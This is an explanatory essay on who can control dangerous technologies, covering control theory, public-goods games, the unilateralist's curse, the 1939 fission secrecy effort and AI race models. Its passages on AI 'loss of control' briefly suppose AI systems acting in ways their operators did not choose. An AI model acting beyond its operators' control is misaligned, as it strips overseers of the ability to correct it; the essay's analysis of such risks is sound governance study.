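# Who can control a powerful technology: one actor, a group of institutions, or all of humanity

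## What it means to control a technology, and at which level

Controlling a dangerous technology means keeping the harm it does within limits that people have chosen. Governments have tried to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and governments and companies are now trying to control artificial intelligence (AI). Their methods range from a laboratory's own safety rules to treaties that bind most of the world's states. One company or government can control some hazards alone. Others require several institutions to act together, and some require everyone to take part, because a single holdout can undo the restraint of all the others.

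A technology's level of control is the smallest set of actors whose decisions are enough to keep its harm within bounds. Single-actor control requires only one person, company or state. Group control requires several institutions or states to act together, and global control requires all or nearly all of humanity to do so.

### Setting goals and reaching them

Many warnings about AI concern a "loss of control", but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that they seldom explain what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to choose goals that are within reach but would not come about by themselves, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Someone who wins the lottery without cheating did not control the result, because no method would have produced it reliably. Planning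 to travel faster than light is not control either, because the goal is out of reach.

Chin and colleagues set out four requirements that a person or organisation must meet to be in control. They draw these largely from cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. A delivery company that wants to deliver parcels on time and at a profit illustrates all four.

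- It must be able to set goals and change them. If bad weather closes a road, delivery by truck may no longer be attainable, and the company has to choose another form of transport, accept a delay or cancel.
- It needs a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Dispatchers find out where the trucks are, pick a new route, send it to the driver and then check again.
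- It needs enough capacity to respond to whatever goes wrong. The cyberneticist Ashby called this "requisite variety" in 1956: the range of responses has to match the range of disturbances. A company with no spare trucks, or one that checks on its fleet once a week, fails here however clever its dispatchers are.
- Its drivers' goals must fit the company's own wherever the two meet. Whether a driver learns the guitar after work is irrelevant. Whether he keeps to the schedule is not, and since the company cannot steer each truck from the office, it relies on rules and bonuses.

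A group of states that wants to restrain a weapon must meet the same four requirements. It must agree on a limit, detect breaches, respond to them with enough force, and consist of members who would rather keep the agreement than break it. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts as capacity in Ashby's sense. An inspectorate that may search any site but never dares to would have very little capacity.

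None of this is absolute control, which Chin and colleagues regard as impossible. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing every sheep. How reliable control has to be depends on how much harm a failure would do. In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Bess (2022) imagines a bet that pays the winner a million dollars but kills the loser's family. Some people might take it if the chance of losing were one in a trillion, but hardly anyone would at one in twenty. A ban that a few parties break can therefore still be a success if the weapon is limited in its effects, but a disaster if the weapon is destructive enough.

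Chin and colleagues apply their definition to individuals, coordinated groups and humanity, asking in each case whether people keep control of their own affairs as AI spreads. For the individual, they cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57 percent of the test problems, against 73 percent among people who had never had the assistant. Here an individual lost some capacity, but perhaps the user, the company that sells the assistant or a regulator could have prevented the loss. The level of control concerns who can restrain the technology, rather than who loses capacity.

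The two schemes also classify actors differently. Chin and colleagues count a firm or a nation-state as a coordinated group because its members have their own goals. Under the scheme based on level of control, it is a single actor because one decision by its leaders can be enough to stop a project.

Humanity as a whole has no central authority, and nobody designed a control loop for it. In Chin and colleagues' view, it has still run such a loop to protect the ozone layer. Scientists detected that the layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) responsible, the bans took effect, and the layer is gradually recovering. So global control can exist without a world government, at least for a problem like this one.

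### Development, possession, use and accidents

People who call for control of a technology may want to stop others from developing, possessing or using it, or they may only want to prevent accidents. The level of control can differ for each aim.

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews many historical attempts to control technologies, including some that targeted their development. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, which ruled out most federally funded work on embryonic stem cells. Private funders carried on, several US states offered money to keep researchers from moving abroad, and the field continued in America and elsewhere. Congress could decide what the federal government funded, but not whether the research took place.

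Efforts against nuclear weapons have concentrated on possession. Sandberg notes that the general scientific secrets got out, but governments could still restrict access to raw materials, processes and key components, and they backed this up with political pressure. The United Nations' 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons instead restricts use, forbidding its parties to employ laser weapons meant to blind people. Weapon makers have since produced lasers that dazzle soldiers or blind sensors, which may partly get around the ban.

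Preventing accidents is a separate problem. Bess distinguishes the technical difficulty of making a powerful invention work properly from the difficulty of governing the politics, commerce and military planning around it, which he thinks is greater. The first atomic test, in July 1945, illustrates the difference. An automated sequence fired the device, but four people along the chain of command held switches that could stop it. The last was Donald Hornig, a 25-year-old chemist, who watched a dial, ready to stop the test, until the count reached zero. He could have prevented a faulty detonation, but his switch gave him no say over whether the United States would build more bombs or drop them on cities.

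With AI, accidents are harder to distinguish from use, because the system may come to act in ways its operators did not choose. Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in a 2014 statement, which Bess quotes, that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. An agreement about who may own such systems would address only the first of these issues.

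### Who can cause the harm, and who can prevent it

Bess argues that fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and AI create planet-level dangers that only planet-level solutions can address. That may be right for all four, but it does not follow from the size of the dangers alone. We need to distinguish three quantities: how many people a hazard threatens, how few actors can cause it, and how few can prevent it. Discussions of control often merge the last two.

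A large asteroid on course for Earth would threaten everyone, and nobody would have caused it. If deflection works at all, one state with the right spacecraft could protect the whole world, including countries that contributed nothing. In 2022 Bess still thought it far from clear that people could do anything about such an asteroid. Economists would call deflection a best-shot task, in which the largest single effort decides the outcome for everyone.

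A single laboratory could release a contagious weapon even if every other laboratory behaved well. Bess quotes George Church, a Harvard biologist and one of the founders of synthetic biology (the engineering of new organisms), who considers the field potentially more dangerous than chemical or nuclear weapons because organisms copy themselves, spread and evolve. Church worries in particular about lone agents and untrained amateurs working outside any institution. One self-copying agent, the influenza of 1918 to 1920, killed about 50 million people. To prevent a deliberate release, everyone able to make the weapon has to refrain or be stopped, so this resembles a weakest-link task, where the smallest effort determines the outcome.

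Nuclear weapons do not fit either pattern neatly. Any state that has them could cause a catastrophe by itself, so preventing one requires every nuclear state to hold back. But building them requires rare materials and large industrial plants, so a fairly small group of suppliers can keep many other states from acquiring them.

Other harms arise only when many actors contribute. *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, a summary of a later paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a danger he calls "worse global warming": very many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilisation. Prevention needs wide participation here too, but unlike with a contagious weapon, it can tolerate a few defectors, because each adds only a little to the total damage.

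The number of actors who must exercise restraint can change while the hazard stays the same. If two laboratories can make a pathogen today and two thousand can make it in ten years, the pathogen will be no deadlier, but a thousand times as many laboratories will have to refrain from making it. The number also depends on the point of intervention. Preventing the release may require restraint everywhere, whereas a good enough vaccine could limit the epidemic even if only one country developed it.

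### Whether any level is enough

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a reason to doubt that anyone's decision can make a lasting difference. His "technological completion conjecture" is that, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, a government that withheld money from a line of research would only delay the capability. It would still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general advances in instruments and understanding had made the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort was enough.

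Sandberg supports this with examples. Leonardo da Vinci envisioned flight by airscrew centuries before anyone built a helicopter. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although workshops in his time could probably have made the parts. The biologist J.B.S. Haldane wrote about genetic engineering for human health in 1923, and the scientist He Jiankui has since made heritable genetic changes in humans without state oversight.

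A list like this is weak evidence, because it contains only ideas that came true. The conjecture also has no deadline, so no record of failures could refute it. Bostrom acknowledges that it might be false if some physically possible capability is too difficult to develop however hard people try, or if people never get round to developing a technology they could have developed.

Bess rejects the idea that feasible inventions are unavoidable, and his main example is supersonic flight. Aircraft went from 6.8 miles per hour in Orville Wright's first powered flight to more than 540 by the end of the Second World War, and in the 1950s some science-fiction writers expected hypersonic travel between continents by 2000. But airlines preferred cheap seats and efficient engines, and today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. This is a good argument against the belief that people must use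 whatever they can build. It is a much weaker argument against Bostrom's conjecture, because engineers did build Concorde, and humanity then mostly chose not to use the capability. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it.

Even if the conjecture is true, people can still control who possesses a technology, how it is used and when it arrives. Sandberg's main reply concerns timing. He borrows from Bostrom the idea of "differential technology development", which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. He suggests there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. On this reasoning, a ten-year delay is worth having even if no ban lasts for ever, and a single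 government or a small group can sometimes achieve such a delay.

The reply is least convincing for a weapon that is cheap, easy to hide and not yet matched by any defence. Sandberg finds that none of the bans he reviews was fully effective, and he expects that somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies of this kind regardless of the law. Global control would have to stop everyone who tried to do so until a defence existed.

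Chin and colleagues mention a more radical doubt, that humans never controlled technology and so have no control to lose. One argument for it treats invention as a kind of evolution. The French philosopher Alain observed that every fishing boat in Brittany was copied from an earlier one. Bad boats sank and nobody copied them, so in a sense the sea shaped the fleet. Software engineers would be in much the same position as the boatbuilders, producing variations from which users and markets select. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, reach a similar conclusion from social theory. They argue that social systems follow their own internal logic, and that an outsider can disturb them but never control them.

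Chin and colleagues answer that this is largely a dispute about words. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, much as a delivery company does with its drivers. Chin and colleagues call that control when it reliably leads to the desired result. They add that someone can be in control of one goal but not another. Probably nobody has ever steered invention as a whole, but governments did phase out CFCs. The evolutionary argument is more useful as a warning about method, because if users and markets do much of the selecting, rules that bind only the designers will miss a good part of the process.

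The last difficulty is timing, known as the Collingridge dilemma after Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people don't know its harmful effects well enough to regulate it. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is often too embedded in economic and social life to change easily. More early research only partly helps. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that young technologies are still changing and that many of their effects appear only after wide use.

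Collingridge favoured correctable decisions over better forecasting. A decision is correctable if mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to reverse. This is sensible advice for a product standard or a licensing rule, but it doesn't help with an engineered pathogen that has already escaped, because even the first mistake may be impossible to correct.

In such cases people have to rely on foresight, and with weapons they have sometimes had enough. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Before the first test, Hans Bethe found this extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski and a colleague later showed in detail why it could not happen. States also acted early in banning blinding lasers. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, this was the first time since 1868 that they had prohibited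 a weapon of military interest before its use on the battlefield.

Harm is easier to foresee when a device is designed to cause it. Dual-use technologies such as AI, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, are therefore more exposed to Collingridge's dilemma. Waiting also tends to raise the level at which control is needed, because a late restriction will also need the cooperation of the firms and states that have come to depend on the technology.

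## How many actors must cooperate to prevent the harm

A late restriction usually needs more cooperation than an early one, but the amount also depends on how separate efforts combine. If three countries spend different sums on preventing the same disaster, their protection may depend on all three sums together, on the largest one or on the smallest. Economists call such protection a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay, and one person's benefit takes nothing away from anyone else's. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. He set two other rules beside that one. If X is the amount everyone enjoys and x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n actors, the three rules are:

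- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If three countries contribute efforts of 10, 6 and 2, the result is 18 under the sum rule, 10 under best shot and 2 under weakest link. If the country contributing 2 raises its effort to 3, the result rises to 19 under the sum rule and 3 under weakest link, but stays at 10 under best shot. If the leading country instead goes from 10 to 11, the weakest-link result stays at 2. Under weakest link, a rich country that wants to be safer should therefore spend its next dollar abroad, helping the country that contributes least.

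The rules also change how tempting it is to let others do the work. Under best shot, everyone except the largest contributor can stop contributing without losing any protection, so each actor has a reason to wait for somebody else. Under weakest link, an actor that contributes less than the rest reduces its own protection too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this by having people contribute in sequence. As the theory predicts, free riding was greatest under best shot and least under weakest link.

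For weakest-link hazards, the incentive can push contributions up or down. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that each player's best reply in such a game is to match the lowest contribution among the others. If everyone else puts in 10, a player does best to put in 10. If one of them puts in 2, anything above 2 is wasted, so the others do best to drop to 2 as well. Cooperation therefore fails more from a lack of trust than from greed. The paper proposes letting players commit to a rule for responding to one another instead of to a fixed amount, and the rule that stands out is to match the minimum. Arms-control agreements with reciprocal obligations work somewhat like this, although no computer program can carry out a disarmament treaty automatically.

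Few real hazards follow any of the three rules exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot rules as extreme cases, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in between. For a weaker-link good, the smallest contributions matter most, but larger ones still help. Epidemic control is probably a weaker-link good, because a country with poor surveillance can let an outbreak spread, but good hospitals and vaccines elsewhere will still save many people.

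### Five kinds of global public good

Hirshleifer's rules describe how contributions combine, whoever makes them. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett extended the idea to states, which have no government above them to collect contributions, and distinguished five types of global public good.

| Type | What supply depends on | Example | Who has an incentive to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
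| Single best effort | The best effort by one state or coalition | Deflecting an asteroid | Any capable state that would gain more than it pays |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease | Each state, if it expects all the others to do their part |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all states | Limiting climate change | Few states acting alone, since most of the benefit goes to others |
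| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Each state wants the others to refrain, but may gain by breaking ranks |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | Nearly every state, once enough others have joined |

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that applied the scheme to AI, explains that the asteroid is the easy case because at least one country would probably find deflection both affordable and in its own interest. Coordination is easy because once most ships and laboratories use the same clock, a country that keeps its own only inconveniences itself, so nobody has to enforce the standard.

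Aggregate effort is harder because the costs and benefits fall on different people. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 10 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of 100 countries, including itself. The world gains 100, but the country that cuts is 9 worse off. If every country reasons this way, none of them cuts, and all are worse off than if they all had.

A single failure can spoil either the eradication of a disease or mutual restraint from nuclear war, but eradication requires every country to act, including countries too poor to do so without help. Mutual restraint costs no money and is required only of actors who could cause the harm, so it is a task for all of humanity only if almost anyone can build the weapon.

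A single hazard may also involve several of these tasks. Barrett classifies non-proliferation as mutual restraint but securing nuclear materials as weakest link, because a thief needs only one badly guarded store. Suppressing an outbreak at its source counts as a single best effort, while preventing new diseases from emerging is a weakest-link task. Labels such as "biological weapons" or "AI" are therefore too broad for choosing a level of control.

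Mutual restraint is the hardest of the five to secure when each actor expects to gain from acting first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", rational actors deploy early even though doing so has negative expected value. A higher risk of catastrophe doesn't deter them, and it widens the range of conditions under which they race to a socially harmful result. This seems less strange if the catastrophe would hit everyone, because an actor that expects its rival to deploy can't escape the danger by holding back and would only give up the chance to win the race.

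*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result from different assumptions. States in its model choose between safety and racing, and may regard a catastrophe as worse than losing to the rival. A state that is ahead, and so likely to win, may then pause because it fears that winning could bring catastrophe. Both papers' results depend on assumptions about what leaders believe and value, and neither model can show which assumptions fit actual leaders. The results do suggest that an actor who fears a catastrophe will hold back only if it also believes that its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely.

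### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even when every actor cares only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) includes geoengineering as an example. Twenty technologically advanced countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good, but one concludes the opposite and releases them, so the planet cools. Barrett's table lists geoengineering as a single best effort, which means one willing country is enough to supply it, whether or not the world needs the cooling.

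In their model, some initiative has a true value V* for the world, which nobody knows. Each of n actors forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too high as too low. Write F(d) for the probability that an error is no larger than d. If the initiative is really harmful, so that V* is negative, an actor goes ahead only when its error is large enough to outweigh V*, and the chance of that is p = 1 − F(−V*). All n actors hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one acts is

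P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each actor has a 10 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, and one mistake is enough to cause the harm. The risk is then 10 percent with one actor, about 41 percent with five (1 − 0.9⁵), and about 88 percent with twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰). It rises because there are more chances for someone to be wrong, even though no actor is more reckless. For twenty actors to be as safe as one, each would have to make the mistake only about once in 190 times.

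*The Unilateralist's Curse*, a 2013 working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, works out a case in which a harmful initiative has a true value of −1 and actors' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor has about a 16 percent chance of judging the initiative worthwhile, so with only four actors, the chance that at least one acts is roughly 50 percent. The paper also proves that this chance approaches certainty as the number of actors grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

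The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winner is whoever valued the item most, and Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that this person may well have paid too much. The winner can regularly overpay even when the average bidder values the item accurately. Similarly, a group's average opinion of a dangerous experiment may be sound, but the most optimistic member decides whether it happens.

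Rabbits in Australia are a historical example. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but by the middle of the nineteenth century almost nobody had. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England to hunt, expecting that a few would do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse can also block attempts at control. When an agreement needs everyone's consent, the member most pessimistic about it can stop it. If each of twenty states has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, a treaty that needs all twenty fails 88 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as examples, though they accept that some of those vetoes reflect national interests. Drafters can avoid the problem by letting a treaty take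 effect once a set number of states have ratified it, but then it doesn't bind the states that refuse to join.

### What changes when errors are correlated

The figures of 41 and 88 percent assume that actors make mistakes independently. Real actors read the same papers, employ people from the same universities and sometimes rely on the same intelligence reports. If twenty actors all adopt one analyst's conclusion, they are in effect making a single judgment, and the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead falls from 88 to 10 percent.

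Most cases lie between fully shared and fully independent judgement. Suppose that half the time all the actors follow a common judgement, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the other half each actor judges separately, with the same chance of error. The risk that at least one actor is wrong is then about 25 percent with five actors and 49 percent with twenty. This risk rises much more slowly than if the actors always judged separately, so treating each laboratory or state as an independent judge will overstate it.

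Correlation does not make any individual actor more careful, though. If twenty actors each have a 10 percent chance of error, an average of two will wrongly go ahead, whether or not their errors are linked. If the errors are independent, usually one, two or three actors will go ahead. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 90 percent chance that none will and a 10 percent chance that all twenty will. Correlation is therefore an improvement for a contagious weapon, where one release may be as bad as twenty. For a harm that grows with each contributor, it replaces frequent small losses with a rare enormous one.

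Shared mistakes also weaken the safeguard of asking other people. A majority vote is useful because voters' mistakes tend to cancel out, but they can't if everyone has made the same one. Citing Ladha (1992), the 2013 paper notes that voting can tolerate some correlation. A bias that everyone shares, such as excitement about a new field, is worse because it raises each actor's chance of error, and then even a lone actor may well go ahead with something harmful.

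### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole is no longer biased toward acting. They suggest three ways to do this.

One natural remedy is for the actors to share information and talk, but this fails in some of the most dangerous cases. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of a team that has accidentally made HIV transmissible through the air and can't decide whether to publish. The team can't consult all the world's virologists without giving away the discovery.

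Each actor can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on her own, much as an experienced bidder offers less than her own estimate of what a painting is worth. Before acting, she supposes that she is the only one willing. Everyone else would then have considered the action and decided against it, which is evidence that she is mistaken. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, a lone actor can proceed on any estimated benefit above zero, but two actors should each require at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1.

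*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the original mathematics of the unilateralist's curse but objects that people often discuss it as if it applied to all well-meaning agents, when it applies only to naive ones. In the post's example, scientists decide separately whether to publish a risky paper, and each receives a private signal, correct 75 percent of the time, about whether publication is good or bad. If the paper is harmful and fifteen naive scientists follow their signals, the chance that at least one publishes is about 99 percent. Fifteen fully rational scientists would each publish only 15 percent of the time even after a favourable signal, which lowers that chance to about 43 percent. It stays near that level however many scientists there are.

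The harm is no longer inevitable, but a 43 percent chance is still high. On the same numbers, caution would also keep the rational scientists from publishing a good paper about 18 percent of the time. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. The post recommends collaborating rather than reasoning alone, which seems right, at least where the participants can identify one another and their errors are fairly independent.

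The remaining remedy is deference, in which people keep their own beliefs but let the group or an appointed member decide what to do. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, since that person's error is as likely to be too low as too high. A majority vote does better, because a single very inaccurate estimate can't determine the result. Where the law already assigns the decision to somebody, people can follow the law. American microbiologists created their own procedure in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) until a conference could agree on safety rules.

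For a technology that crosses borders, deferring to national law only moves the problem from laboratories to governments. Even if every laboratory obeys its government, the most optimistic government will permit the experiment that all the others forbid. Voting has a similar weakness. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries voting on a geoengineering project. Four would respect the majority's decision, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. The principle of conformity can restrain only people who both want to do right and doubt their own judgement.

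Conformity can also be a mistake. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most of the colleagues who had access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the principle of conformity, stresses that even Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the principle, concede that history does not clearly favour it. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the right group to make Ellsberg's decision might have included the public as well as officials with a security clearance.

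I find the objection strong for whistleblowing but weak for weapons. A misguided leak does limited damage, and dissent often does a lot of good. With an engineered pathogen, a single mistake could outweigh the good done by many successful acts of defiance.

### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In 1939 and 1940, physicists twice tried to restrain themselves in this way. In January 1939 they learned that uranium nuclei can split, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, saw that this might lead to a bomb. A bomb would need a chain reaction, which is possible only if each splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing whether uranium releases enough, because he feared that German scientists would use the result.

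Szilard had no authority over anyone. His colleague Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and secrecy contrary to scientific morality. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the bomb would work. By mid-March their experiments had shown that fission does release neutrons, and they sent their results to the *Physical Review*. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy again, and Fermi agreed to abide by the wish of the majority, which is almost exactly the voting rule that Bostrom and colleagues would recommend. Columbia asked the journal to delay the papers.

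The vote did not include Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, the only other group doing a similar experiment. The team had just published its finding that fission releases neutrons, but no one had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French to ask them to hold back further results. Under the plan, authors would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date but postpone printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading physicists in Britain promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its work, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

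Joliot refused, and Weart lists his team's reasons, few of which were foolish. The French thought that a bomb was many years away and that nuclear power would come first. Joliot believed in open science. If others published first, his team might lose both credit and the money it needed for research. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the margins of American physics. They had also read a news report that wrongly suggested a group in Washington had already published the same discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives a slightly different reason. It says that Joliot apparently refused because of a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

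In either version, the agreement collapsed partly because of a false or outdated belief that someone else had stopped cooperating. This is the trust problem found in weakest-link games, but the participants also sincerely disagreed about the danger, and there was some professional rivalry. The unilateralist's curse model covers only the disagreement about the danger.

After Joliot refused, Columbia gave up and released its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to alert his government, and in Germany scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the publication set off officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

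When war broke out in September, French, British and German scientists stopped publishing on fission for their own reasons. Lew Kowarski, a member of Joliot's team, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* that the Paris and Columbia groups had until then worked by "collaboration by publication". American journals still accepted fission papers. The US government's uranium committee left physicists to decide whether to publish, so Szilard persuaded individual colleagues to hold papers back. One of the withheld results was Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. No one can know how much Fermi's figure would have helped them, but Weart thinks it might conceivably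 have changed the course of the war.

This piecemeal secrecy didn't stop every sensitive paper. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who hadn't seen the connection with fission, published the first step toward making plutonium. By then Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, was writing to the editors of scientific journals to ask them to send sensitive papers to a committee before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee had stopped publication of all important American fission research. The Smyth Report stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary. TIME noted that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

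Breit succeeded partly because the war had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. It also helped that Breit needed only the consent of the editors through whom all the laboratories published, whereas Szilard had needed the consent of every laboratory capable of the experiment. Breit's plan also let scientists withhold their papers without losing credit for a discovery, since each paper would eventually be published with its original date. APS News (2024), the newsletter of the American Physical Society, describes later letters in which three leading physicists debated when to release the withheld work.

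The success was narrower than Szilard's original aim. The committee controlled American journals, and it kept knowledge from Germany while the United States built the bomb. After the war, many of the project's scientists argued there was "no secret to be kept". According to *A tale of openness and secrecy* in Physics Today, they thought Soviet physicists could discover the same facts, and that secrecy could at best slow another country slightly, with serious drawbacks.

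### One actor that can compel the others

Breit reduced the number of people whose consent he needed without forcing anybody, but compulsion can reduce it to one. In *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor sets out Thomas Hobbes's classic argument for compulsion. Everyone would prefer peace through mutual restraint to a war of all against all, but without a state no individual has an incentive to hold back. It is therefore rational for them all to set up a government strong enough to make everybody keep the peace.

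Suppose two states can each build a dangerous weapon. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither builds it and 1 if both do. If only one builds it, the builder gets 4 and the other gets 0. Building is better whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so both build and get 1 instead of 3. Now suppose an enforcer reliably imposes a penalty of 2 on any builder. If the rival refrains, building yields 2 and refraining yields 3. If the rival builds, building yields −1 and refraining yields 0. Both states therefore refrain. The weapon is as dangerous and as easy to build as before, but control now depends only on the enforcer's decision.

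How many actors must cooperate depends on who can enforce restraint, as well as on the technology. A government that can inspect and punish every laboratory on its territory can restrain them without their voluntary cooperation. A state with a decisive military lead might be able to restrain other states in the same way, a possibility the United States considered while it alone had atomic bombs. A world authority with similar powers would make restraint everywhere the task of a single actor.

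The enforcer must be able to detect breaches, which is far easier for uranium plants than for small biological laboratories, and its threats must be believable. If a penalty of 2 falls on only one builder in three, the expected penalty is about 0.67, and both states in the example go back to building. If a state resists, the enforcer may also have to either give way or fight a war to prevent a weapon.

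Restraining the enforcer is harder. In the earlier calculation, putting one decision-maker in charge of twenty actors cuts the risk of a mistaken release from 88 percent to 10 percent, but only if the decision-maker is as well-meaning as the actors in the model and no more prone to error. Bostrom and colleagues make a related criticism of the rule that the tallest person decides, which offers no protection against that person's biases. In their 2013 paper, they add that better coordination among people who are already powerful can harm everyone else, as when mafia bosses learn to hold their cartel together. An enforcer with its own interests could keep the dangerous technology for itself, and the power it uses to restrain the others would make it very difficult for them to stop it.

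## The features of a technology that make it easier or harder to control

A uranium plant is easier for an enforcer to find than a small biological laboratory because the two technologies differ in what they require, what they cost and how much an outsider can see. These features largely determine how many people could cause harm with a technology, and so whether controlling it requires one actor, a group or nearly everyone.

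### Materials, cost and visibility

A smaller group can control a technology that depends on scarce materials, because a few suppliers can refuse to sell. Nuclear weapons, for example, require fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. It is rare and must be refined at great expense in plants unsuited to other purposes. Sandberg regards this as luck, since nothing guaranteed it in advance. If household ingredients had been enough, he thinks civilisation could very plausibly have ended once the recipe became widely known.

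High cost also makes a technology easier to control, because it excludes amateurs, small firms and poor states, but costs often fall. The price of a solar module drops by about 20 percent each time the total number ever shipped doubles, a rate Sandberg describes as fairly typical of manufacturing. After ten doublings, the price is down by almost 90 percent. A dangerous technology whose price fell this way would spread from governments to companies and then to individuals, and controlling it would depend on more actors at each step.

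Some parts of a technology can cost more than others. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) discusses lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a human operator. Building the hardware for a swarm may take the resources of a large actor, but the software is easy to copy. An agreement among a few big manufacturers might therefore limit swarms, but it would do little to stop someone from converting a single drone into an autonomous weapon.

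The more visible a technology is, the easier it is to tell who is complying with limits on it. Between the world wars, shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that visibility can also vary within one weapons programme. The reactors and enrichment plants that produce fissile material are few, large and slow. Turning the material into a bomb is a small, quick job that a state can pass off as testing of conventional explosives. Inspectors could check a ban on producing the material at a handful of plants, but to check a ban on bomb-making they might have to search many military bases.

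### Knowledge, demand and decision points

A stockpile is easier for a state to control than a method, which can't be taken back once it is published. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so Ufimtsev published it, and American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. When knowledge spreads this easily, control has to move from one actor towards a group of institutions or all of humanity.

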